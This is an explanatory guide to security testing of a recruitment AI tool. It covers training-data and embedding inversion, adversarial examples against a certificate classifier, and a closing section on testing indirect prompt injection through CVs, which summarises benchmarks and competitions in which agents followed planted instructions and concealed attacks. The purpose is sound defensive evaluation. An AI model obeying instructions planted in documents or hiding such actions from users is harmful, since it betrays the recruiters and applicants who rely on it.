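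Researchers still disagree about how well these attacks work. They usually measure success by using a second classifier, trained on the same private data as the attacked model, to check whether a reconstructed face shows the right person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) reassessed 27 attack set-ups and found that many reconstructions counted as successes did not look like the target person. These images contained features that misled both the attacked model and the second classifier, so the usual method overstated how much private information leaked.

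Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) argue in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that standard tests understate how much these attacks can recover, because the attacks stop too early. With simple changes to adapt the attack to each model, they recovered images from FaceScrub, a set of face photographs, at 1.16 to 6.59 times the usual rate. The increases were largest for the defences with the strongest reported privacy. Smith and colleagues also found that the measured rate changed with the classifier used to judge the reconstructions. The same test can also overstate recovery if its classifier accepts bad reconstructions, so a tester should adapt the attack to the model and have people check a sample of the reconstructed faces.

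The term "model inversion" can be confusing. *Input Extraction*, a web page from the research organisation RAND, uses it to mean recovering what users typed or uploaded, not what was in the training data. A report is clearer if it states what the tester tried to recover.

### Averages, guesses and individual records

In a successful reconstruction, the tester may have recovered a class average, guessed something about a person that anyone could have guessed, or recovered information from that person's own record. To distinguish between these, the tester can repeat the attack on matched people or records outside the training data, and also try to get the answer without using the model.

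Attribute inference shows why both comparisons are necessary. The attacker knows most of a record and tries to infer a missing sensitive detail. Suppose the job application form asks for the applicant's current salary in one of four bands. The tester fills in the rest of a past application, tries each band and picks the one to which the tool gives the highest probability. This band is correct for 70% of past applicants, which looks like a serious leak.

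The tester then runs the same attack on the 999 held-out applications and compares it with a guess based only on job title and experience. With 999 applicants in each group, the results might be:

| Method | Applicants in the training data | Held-out applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from job title and experience, without the tool | 58% | 58% |
| Band with the highest probability from the tool | 70% | 62% |

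Anyone could have got 58% right without the tool. The tool adds 4 points for people it was not trained on, because it has learned general patterns in salaries. Only the remaining 8 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 12, come from having an applicant's own record in the training data. If the tool had scored 70% both on people in the training data and on people outside it, the employer would have had no evidence of a leak from individual records, although it might still object to how accurately the tool guesses salaries.

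Accuracy can be misleading when one answer is common. If 95% of applicants have no criminal record, guessing "none" every time is 95% accurate, so the tester should also report how many of the other 5% the attack identified.

A tester can compare a reconstructed face with the photographs used in training, other photographs of the same person and photographs of similar-looking strangers. If the face resembles the strangers as closely as it resembles the person, the attack has recovered only a general type of face. If it resembles all the person's photographs equally, the attack has revealed what the person looks like but not a particular training image. A closer match to the training photographs, especially in details such as the background, would be evidence that the attack recovered an individual record.

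Differential privacy adds calibrated noise during training, which limits how much anyone can learn from the presence of one record. It would therefore limit the 8-point difference in the salary example, but it is not meant to remove the general patterns behind the other 4 points.

### Recovering text from stored embeddings

The recruitment tool's document store could also expose interview notes. Search systems of this kind often find relevant notes by converting each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looking for passages with similar numbers. An attacker who obtains the embeddings can try to recover the passages from them, which is called embedding inversion. Embeddings may therefore be unsafe to share, even though people can't read them. The extraction and membership tests would miss this risk because the interview notes may never have been in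 any model's training data.

If φ is the embedding model and e = φ(x) is the embedding of a text x, the attacker looks for a text x̂ that is approximately equal to x, as *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) defines the problem. The best-known method, vec2text, uses two trained models, one to make a first guess and one to correct it:

1. The first model produces a guess from the stored embedding.
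2. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model.
3. The second model compares the two embeddings and edits the guess to bring them closer together.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the guess stops improving.

This method can recover short texts accurately with enough corrections, according to *ctELM* (2026), a study of embeddings of clinical trial texts. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted vec2text to current commercial embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, a range that includes an interviewer's note such as "Candidate disclosed a heart condition and asked for flexible hours." With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

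Elaasar and Lopes caution that they tested only one version of the attack and did not measure how often it recovers sensitive details. A recovered note that doesn't exactly match the original may still contain a name and a diagnosis. Longer notes may be harder to recover.

*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares the known reconstruction methods and finds that, besides the stored embeddings, all of them require either access to the embedding model or a set of texts paired with their embeddings. If the employer uses a commercial embedding model, an attacker can pay for access to the same one. Some newer methods need no leaked pairs. Zero2Text, for example, has a language model propose sentences and keeps those whose embeddings best match the target.

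To test the document store, the tester could write 200 invented interview notes, each with a made-up name and a sensitive detail, and try to recover the details from the notes' embeddings. As a control, the tester would repeat the attack with the embeddings swapped between notes. Suppose the attack recovers the right detail for 60 notes with the correct embeddings and for 4 with the swapped ones. The 4 are probably lucky guesses, since many notes mention similar things, and about 56 of the 60 come from the embeddings. In that case, the employer should protect the embeddings as carefully as the notes.

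## Testing a classifier with slightly altered inputs

An applicant who wants a forged certificate to pass only needs to know how to alter the scan slightly so that the classifier labels it "genuine", and doesn't need to know anything about the training data. A scan altered in this way is an adversarial example. The tester measures how easily an attacker could produce one by searching for suitable changes and counting how many images the classifier still labels correctly.

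### What counts as a small change

Let f be the classifier, x an image and y its correct label. An adversarial example is an altered image x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ is its size and ε is the largest size the tester allows. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the label the attacker chose in advance. The two kinds of attack are the same for a classifier with only two labels.

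There are three common measures of size, usually with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

- **ℓ∞:** the largest change to any one pixel. A limit of 8/255 lets every pixel move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and white.
- **ℓ2:** the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- **ℓ0:** the number of pixels that change.

They can disagree about which of two changes is smaller. Take a greyscale scan of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels:

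| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 31.4 | 1,000,000 |
| 400 pixels go from white to black, enough to alter a printed grade | 1 | 20 | 400 |

A recruiter might not notice the first change, while the second alters what the certificate says, even though it is smaller when measured by ℓ2. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explain that a size limit assumes changes within it leave the correct label the same. The tester has to check this assumption for the images being used.

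The assumption that small changes preserve an input's meaning works badly for text. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and preserve the meaning. In tabular data, a year of experience and a pound of salary have no common scale, and some combinations of values are impossible. For malware, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the change may not need to be small, as long as the altered program still does its damage. For such data, listing the edits an attacker could make is better than setting a limit, ε, on the size of the change.

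### How the search works

With the model's weights, a tester can calculate the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of making each pixel slightly brighter. The most widely used search, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one step many times:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α × sign(∇L(xₜ, y))]

Every pixel's value changes by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss L. The function Π then pulls back any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the valid brightness range.

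A tester who sees only the model's scores can't calculate the gradient but can estimate it by altering the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. The tester can also try random changes and keep those that help, a method that *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes as common.

If the classifier returns only a label, most small changes to an image have no visible effect. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) therefore starts with an image so noisy that the label has already changed, and moves it towards the original until it reaches the boundary where the label flips. There it tries small random changes to find which direction leads further into the wrong label. It takes a step that way, returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original, and repeats the process.

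In a transfer attack, the attacker uses a surrogate, a similar model that the attacker controls, to make an adversarial example, and then submits the example to the target model.

| What the attacker has | What guides the search | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The gradient | None during the search, which runs on the attacker's copy |
| Scores | Estimated gradients or random trials | Dozens to hundreds |
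| Labels only | Where the label flips | Often thousands |
| A surrogate | The surrogate's gradient | None during the search |

The estimates for scores and labels come mainly from *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), but the number of queries depends on the model and on ε. In *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025), Square Attack, a score-based method, succeeded on 99.8% of images against a standard photograph classifier and needed an average of 401 queries.

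Searches that use only labels also produce fragile results, because their images lie right on the boundary between labels. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports that the classifier gave many such images their original label again once they were saved as ordinary 8-bit files. The recruitment tool's tester should save every altered scan in the format applicants upload, reopen it, and count it as a success only if its label is still changed.

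### How well examples transfer

The employer's plan assumes an applicant who can train a substitute classifier but cannot query the real one, so transfer attacks are the relevant threat. Their success varies widely. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used the model ResNet-50 to alter 1,000 images, changing each pixel by at most 16/255. A basic ten-step attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on ResNet-50 itself, but only 36.5% on VGG-16, a model of a related type, and 7.5% on ViT, which has a very different design. One attack designed to transfer better succeeded 84.6% of the time on VGG-16 and 46.3% on ViT.

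These rates may partly reflect damage to the images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that a perturbation of 16/255 can lower accuracy just by obscuring the content. They recommend limiting perturbations to 4/255 and using only images that every compared system classifies correctly before perturbation.

The main defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the developer adds such examples to the training data with their correct labels. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that surrogates trained this way produce examples that transfer better, so the tester should include one.

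Perturbations also transfer to some commercial systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) made perturbations on public image models and tested them on six commercial models that accept both images and text. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

### Robust accuracy

Suppose the tester has 1,000 certificate scans and the classifier gets 940 right. Under the strongest attack, 410 stay correct. These counts give two measures with different denominators:

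- Robust accuracy is the share of all images that stay correct: 410 / 1,000 = 41%.
- The success rate on correctly classified images is (940 − 410) / 940 = 56%.

Dividing the 590 errors by 1,000 would give 59%, but that figure blames the attack for 60 mistakes the classifier makes anyway.

When a test uses several attacks, evaluators should pick the strongest one for each image separately. An image counts as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly under every attack. If the classifier labels 430 images correctly under one attack and 520 under another, fewer than 430 may be robust to both, because the attacks can succeed on different images.

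### Standard attack suites

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combines four attacks and has no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses 5,000 queries per image. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the original researchers had reported. For 13 models, it was more than 10 points lower.

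The main public benchmark, RobustBench, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed its entries. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the top model had an accuracy of 93.6% on unaltered images and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, so AutoAttack still succeeded on about a fifth of the images the model had classified correctly. The 98 models had an average robust accuracy of 53.4%, and none dated from after 2024. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes even this simple, well-defined problem as largely unsolved.

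Bunzel found that the robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models with the same or a similar design. An employer might accept more misread certificates in exchange for fewer successful forgeries, but needs accuracy figures for both unaltered and altered images to decide.

An average can hide the weakest cases. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) gave wrong labels to a small share of training images, chosen for being close to the boundary between labels. After adversarial training, a perturbation of up to 8/255 restored the true label for 91.1% of the images whose wrong label the model had learned, compared with an ordinary attack success rate of 36.8%. Because these images were deliberately unusual, the result is weak evidence of how common such weak spots are. The method also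 requires retraining the model, which an outside tester can't do. A simpler check is to record the smallest successful change for each image and look at the lowest values.

### When a weak test makes a model look robust

A failed attack may mean that the classifier is robust or that the search was bad. There are three common reasons for a bad search.

**Hidden gradients.** A gradient-based search can miss adversarial examples close to an input because some models provide no useful gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found this problem in seven of nine defences presented at one conference, and defeated six of the seven completely and one partially (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018). The causes included steps with no usable gradient, random changes to the input, and calculations so deep that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

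Extreme confidence can have the same effect. In a classifier with two labels, the gradient of the loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. If the two scores differ by 200, 1 − p is about 10⁻⁸⁷. A computer typically rounds this to zero, so the search cannot move. Dividing both scores by 100 doesn't change any decision, but it raises 1 − p to 12%. Croce and Hein showed on a real model that rescaling the scores this way made the measured robustness much more accurate.

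OWASP's AI Exchange page *Input threats* lists gradient masking, the general term for hiding gradients, as one way to make a model more robust, but notes that it has limits. Results from Athalye and colleagues suggest that gradient masking mostly defeats weak tests.

Testing with too few attack steps can make a model look more robust than it is. In the transfer benchmark, a one-step attack on ResNet-50 succeeded 49.2% of the time, while a ten-step attack succeeded 99.6% of the time.

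**An attack not adapted to the defence.** If the employer adds a detector that rejects suspicious scans, an attack aimed only at the classifier may trigger it every time. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that such detectors can fail once the search also takes the detector's score into account. Adapting an attack takes judgement. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, and concluded that the process cannot be automated. AutoAttack is automated, so it is only a minimum test, as its developers also say.

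Several checks can reveal a weak test:

| Check | What should happen if the search works |
|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | The success rate hardly changes |
| Compare one step with many | Many steps do better |
| Raise ε | The success rate rises, and reaches 100% when there is no limit |
| Try score-only, label-only and transfer attacks | They rarely succeed where the gradient attack fails |
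| Try 10,000 or more random changes per image | They find nothing that the gradient attack missed |
| Attack a similar model without the defence | The attack succeeds |

For the certificate classifier, the results might be:

| Attack | Images still correct |
|---|---|
| None | 940 |
| Gradient, 1 step | 790 |
| Gradient, 10 steps | 560 |
| Gradient, 100 steps | 432 |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 430 |
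| All attacks combined | 410 |

With a one-step attack, the tester would have reported a robust accuracy of 79%. Going from 100 to 200 steps makes almost no difference, so more steps are unlikely to help. But the other attacks succeed on 20 images where the gradient attack fails, even though the gradient attack uses more information. The tester should find out why before treating 41% as final.

A defence can pass the five checks proposed by Athalye and colleagues and still appear robust mainly because its gradients are hidden, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) show with an example in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. An automated diagnostic in *Auto-ART* (2026) detected 11 of 12 known cases of gradient masking, but with so few cases the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 64% to 100%.

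### Random noise as the control

The 10,000 random changes in the checklist test whether the gradient search missed something. The separate matched control in the employer's plan needs only one random change for each crafted one.

Random noise used as a control should match the crafted change in its typical size per pixel as well as its maximum. PGD often pushes pixels to the limit. Noise drawn uniformly between −8/255 and +8/255 has the same limit, but its root-mean-square change per pixel is only 58% as large as a change of 8/255 everywhere. If the crafted change moves nearly every pixel by the full 8/255, a better control moves each pixel by 8/255, up or down at random.

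Suppose 500 of the 1,000 scans are forgeries and the classifier flags 470 of them. The tester alters those 470 using a substitute classifier, as the plan requires, and the real classifier accepts 94, or 20%. When the same 470 are changed at random instead, it accepts 14, or 3%. It accepts 85 forgeries only with the crafted change, 5 only with the random change and 9 with either. The difference between the two acceptance rates is 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 13 to 21, so the employer's claim that it would be less than 5 points is false.

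This 20% is much lower than the 56% success rate because it applies to an attacker who doesn't have the classifier's weights. If the weights leaked, the 56% figure would be the better guide.

### Certified robustness

The measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true one, because a better attack might still succeed. Certification gives a lower bound by proving, for a particular image, that no change within the limit alters the label. If the tester could prove this for 220 of the 1,000 scans, using the same limit, the true robust accuracy would be between 22% and 41%.

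One way to get a proof is interval bound propagation. It calculates the range of values each part of the network could take if every pixel varied within its limit, and checks whether the correct label always wins. Another is randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least p, that label cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

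R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ at 0.25 and p at 99%, R is 0.58. The tester has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, and it applies only to the smoothed classifier.

A change of 0.58 spread evenly over a million-pixel scan moves each pixel by about 0.15 of a brightness step, too little to store in an 8-bit file. The guarantee holds, but only for much smaller changes than the 8/255 in the attack test. Carlini and colleagues add that a proof for one set of images doesn't cover any others, including scans of next year's certificates. A single counterexample within the certified distance would disprove a guarantee, as Jung and Szyller point out, but wouldn't contradict a measured robust accuracy of 41%.

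### Physical and realistic changes

An applicant who uploads a file controls every pixel, so small digital perturbations are a realistic threat to this classifier. If the employer instead photographed paper certificates at interview, the perturbations would have to survive printing, lighting and the camera, so the tester would need to print the altered certificates and photograph them several times.

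Attackers also don't have to stay within the tester's size limit. OWASP distinguishes faint changes across a whole image from patches, which are visible but can look harmless, such as a small sticker. A patch on a certificate could pass for a stamp even though its pixels might change by far more than 8/255. Results can also depend on how the size of a change is measured. *Auto-ART* reports a worst-case gap between measures that averaged 23.5 percentage points across ten models.

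Rando and colleagues call robustness to small bounded changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general, so the tester should also try slight rotations, shifts, heavy compression and poor lighting. Zhang and colleagues note that simpler methods often achieve the same result as an invisible perturbation. Here the simplest method is a better forgery. If the classifier accepts well-made forgeries, an applicant has little reason to calculate pixel changes, so the test set should include some that have no perturbation.

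## Testing an application with instructions hidden in its data

An applicant may be able to influence the recruitment tool's language model by adding a sentence to their CV, which is simpler than calculating the pixel changes needed to manipulate the certificate classifier. To test for this kind of prompt injection, the tester plants an instruction in material that the tool reads and checks whether the tool follows it.

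### How a document can instruct a model

The system prompt, the recruiter's question and the CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Most applications label each part with a role, such as system, user or tool output, and developers train models to give some roles priority over others. But this priority is only a learned tendency. The model has also learned to act on most sentences worded as instructions, and the labels alone do not stop it from following one in a CV.

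The user is the attacker in a direct injection, but in an indirect one, such as a sentence hidden in a CV, the user is usually a victim who never sees the instruction. OWASP says that how likely an indirect attack is depends on whether the attacker can get the text into the data unnoticed. This is easy with the recruitment tool because anyone can apply for a job.

An injected instruction tells the tool what to do, whereas the false recruiter's note in the bias test only made a claim. CVs also contain legitimate requests, such as "please contact me by email", and a summary that mentions one is correct. In the INFUSE benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the planted text changes what the AI agent does or decides, not if the agent merely notices or quotes it.

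### A test with a harmless marker

A marker action is a harmless action that the tool would almost never take unless told to. For the recruitment tool, it could be adding an unused label, "K7", to a candidate's record. The test works as follows:

1. The tester chooses an entry point from the map in the plan, here the uploaded CV.
2. The tester makes two copies of each CV. One contains an instruction to add the label, and the other contains a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place.
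3. The tester submits both through the page that applicants use.
4. The tester checks in the logs whether each sentence reached the model. Without logs, the tester can plant a made-up fact in the same place in another copy and ask the tool about it.
5. A recruiter's account makes an ordinary request, such as a summary of the candidate.
6. A program checks the candidate's record for the label, and the tester checks whether the summary is correct.

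Checking the record is more reliable than searching the summary for "K7", because the tool might quote the planted sentence without following it. OWASP also finds that checking downstream effects tends to work better than scanning the model's output. For the document store, OWASP recommends planting test instructions in less relevant documents too, since the search step may retrieve them unexpectedly.

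With 100 CVs and one run of each copy, the results might be:

| | With the instruction | With neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence reached the model | 60 | 60 |
| Label added | 12 | 0 |
| Correct summary | 91 | 93 |
| Label added and correct summary | 11 | 0 |

The instruction worked in 12% of CVs, or 20% of those in which it reached the model. The first figure is the success rate against the current tool, but the second is a better guide to what would happen if the employer switched to a file converter that kept hidden text. In 11 of the 12 successful attacks, the recruiter also got a correct summary and so had no reason to suspect anything.

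The marker result may not predict whether the model would take a harmful action. A model might add a label but refuse to send a candidate's data to a stranger. It may also be more likely to follow an instruction to recommend the candidate than one to add an odd label, because a recommendation fits the recruiter's request and the label has nothing to do with it. The tester therefore also needs to test for the outcome the employer fears.

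OWASP also recommends testing the permission checks without the model, by sending commands straight to them. If those checks let the tool email anyone, the employer is relying on the model alone to resist an instruction to do so.

### Whether the tool still does its job

An injection attack can stop an agent from completing the user's task even when the agent doesn't follow the planted instructions. Nguyen and colleagues therefore measured both how often agents followed the instructions and how often they completed the task in INFUSE, which combines 40 computing tasks with 56 attacks. They ran 19 models as agents that could read files and execute commands. GPT-5 followed the planted instructions in 26.3% of attacked runs, often treating them as a legitimate part of the job, but still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them in only 8.4% of runs,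 but its task completion fell from 75.0% without an attack to 52.6% with one.

Across the 18 models with both measurements, average task completion fell from 63% without an attack to 53% with one according to the model judge, and from 36% to 32% according to automated tests. The figures for individual models are rough because each rests on only 40 runs without an attack. Those runs contained no extra text, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the instruction from that of irrelevant text. The recruitment test avoids this problem by including a neutral sentence.

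Task completion also matters when testing defences, because a tool that does nothing would never follow an injected instruction. Nguyen and colleagues added an explicit warning to the prompt against embedded instructions, and tested it on tasks and attacks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to them. The average attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. Task completion rose by 42 percentage points for one model and fell by 17 for another.

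### Why two ways of scoring disagree

INFUSE's two average success rates, 19.6% from the model judge and 15.4% from the checking programs, differ because each method counted some runs as successes that the other did not. Across all attacked runs, including those with defences, the two methods agreed on 5,206 successes. The judge alone counted another 3,367, and the programs alone another 1,022.

Nguyen and colleagues examined 50 cases where the judge and the program disagreed. When only the judge reported a success, the agent had usually started to follow the instruction without finishing. When only the program reported one, the agent had usually done something during its normal work that happened to match the evidence the program checked for. A matched control helps with the second problem, because the same action would also appear in runs with neutral text.

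The judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people agreed that the agent had complied, though the sample deliberately included many disputed cases. A majority vote of three judges from different model families found 95% of such runs.

A low rate can also come from the test set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate by the judge's count, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this result as evidence of robustness, since an agent that stops early may never reach the planted text or have time to act on it.

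Results may not carry over from one application to another. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in a simple agent program and repeated them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22% succeeded. Part of the drop may be due to chance, because they repeated only attacks that had already succeeded once. Even so, a supplier's results from a different application are weak evidence about the employer's tool.

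### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition to test AI agents against indirect injection. The security company Gray Swan AI held it with AI companies and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

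In each scenario, an agent had an ordinary task, and the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a code file. The participant tried to make the agent take a harmful action related to the task. For example, an agent sorting a user's email might mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read.

The attack also had to stay hidden from the user. Most scenarios used two judges:

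- A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action.
- A language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether it concealed the attack. Each score had to be above 7.

(Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.)

This rule suits a competition about attacks that users would miss, but it leaves out harmful actions that the agent discloses. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the second judge, which gives the published 8.5%. For an employer worried about the action itself, the 16% is the more relevant figure.

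### What the competition's rates measure

The rates do not measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text, knew which action to aim for and could retry without limit, while real attackers usually know less. How often an agent fails in ordinary use also depends on how often it meets a planted instruction, which the competition did not measure.

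Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack. That is too strong, because the average includes many failed attempts by inexperienced participants, and a skilled attacker could succeed more often. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 0.5% of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could see the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The published rates are calculated from all attempts, which gives 3.2% overall, compared with 12.8% if only submissions are counted.

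The rates are not a clean ranking either, for several reasons:

- Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, although the organisers hid the models' names.
- A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.
- Three models could not process images and faced only 29 scenarios.
- Most models ran without extended reasoning, but three ran with it.

Large gaps in success rate probably still reflect real differences between the models. Most models faced 130 to 160 participants, and the number of participants had no clear relationship with the success rate. The order of models with similar rates is much weaker evidence of a real difference.

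### Which attacks transfer between models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran a fixed set of 2,679 successful attacks against every model. This gives a fairer comparison because each model faced the same attacks, apart from those that required images. Claude Opus 4.5 again did best, with an attack success rate of 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worst in the competition, had a rate of 45%, lower than Qwen3 VL 235B's 53%.

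The set still favours stronger models, since most of its attacks came from successes against weaker ones. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models, but none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks developed on a weak model may therefore fail to reveal a strong model's vulnerabilities.

Many of the successes were also near-copies. One participant produced 63 almost identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Counting these as 63 weaknesses would exaggerate how much the competition found. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) gives a similar warning about large collections of attacks and reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. The recruitment tool's tester should group similar attacks before counting them and report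 the number of groups alongside the success rate.

### Differences between channels

The same malicious goal can be much easier to achieve through one channel than another. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw, an AI agent with access to real email, chat and other accounts that the testers controlled. They ran 169 attacks with each of five models. An attack counted as successful only if the planted text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. Where possible, they confirmed this with evidence such as sent emails or payment records.

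| Channel | Attacks per model | Success rates across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% for every model |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% to 100% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% to 50% |
| Email | 50 | 2% to 20% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% to 20% |

The way OpenClaw labeled messages probably explains the result in group chats. It passed messages from anyone in the group to the model under the "user" role, so a stranger's message looked like a request from the agent's owner. Emails and web pages arrived as tool output. This may not be the whole explanation, because the chat attacks gave the instruction directly, while the email and document attacks used ten other techniques.

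The overall success rate depends heavily on the mix of channels. For Claude Opus 4.6, 18 of 169 attacks succeeded (10.7%), and 15 of those 18 came through group chat. Giving all five channels equal weight would raise the rate to 30%. All four repository attacks succeeded, but with so few attempts the true rate could be as low as 47% (a one-sided 95% limit).

For the recruitment tool, the tester should find out which message role the application gives each kind of text. If the application pastes the CV into the same message as the recruiter's question, the model has less information to tell them apart. The tester should also measure the success rate separately for CVs, portfolio pages and interview notes.

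### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed set of attacks is useful for comparing versions of a tool, because any change in the result comes from the tool or from chance. But it becomes a less useful measure of security over time, because developers can train models to resist published attacks and build filters that recognise their wording. A falling success rate may then mean only that the tool resists those particular attacks better.

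Published attack sets can also be weak from the start, because researchers avoid releasing attacks that would help criminals. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models they tested. If the recruitment tool runs on one of those closed models, a success rate of zero on this set is almost no evidence that the tool is secure.

In adaptive testing, the tester uses each result to decide what to try next. If a filter blocks an attempt, the tester looks for a form that the filter misses. If the text reaches the model but has no effect, the tester changes how the text relates to the task. A person can do this, or another language model can automate it. Dziemian and colleagues note that recent adaptive attacks easily bypassed defences whose reported attack success rates were 0%.

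Zhao and colleagues built a defence for OpenClaw that filters incoming text and checks every action before the agent takes it. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, it stopped every LivePI attack and interrupted only 9 of 899 actions in ordinary tasks. These results call for caution because the researchers designed the defence for these attacks and did not test it against an attacker trying to get round it. They therefore make no general claim about its security.

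Adaptive results are harder to compare because they depend on the attacker's skill and number of attempts. The tester should state both. The two methods work best together, with a fixed set to track changes and an adaptive search to find what the fixed set misses.

### What developers report for current models

Several developers now publish injection results, but they measure different things. The table's figures for OpenAI's models come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), and those for Anthropic's models come from the news sites The Decoder and VentureBeat.

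| Model (2026) | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan's benchmark | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Direct attacks by an automated attacker | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
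| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Indirect attacks | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | Direct attacks | 0.01% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | Indirect attacks | 2.87% | Cross |

OpenAI's models resisted direct attacks far better than indirect ones, which are the main concern for a tool that reads CVs. If each attempt had a 2.87% chance of success, ten independent attempts would give an applicant about a 25% chance of succeeding at least once. For Opus 4.6, the same calculation at 17.8% per attempt gives an 86% chance after ten attempts, but the measured rate was only 78.6% after 200, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

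The same model also resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, so a single figure for a model can be misleading. The figures also don't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's models are safer, because the two companies report different results. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared what companies had published and found that Anthropic reported results for four kinds of application and for repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks through connected services, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.

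According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. But the card warns that the model is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some cases. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists pasted text in user messages among the areas where the model behaves differently from Opus 5. Before upgrading, an employer whose tool pastes CVs into the recruiter's message should test whether the model follows instructions hidden in them.

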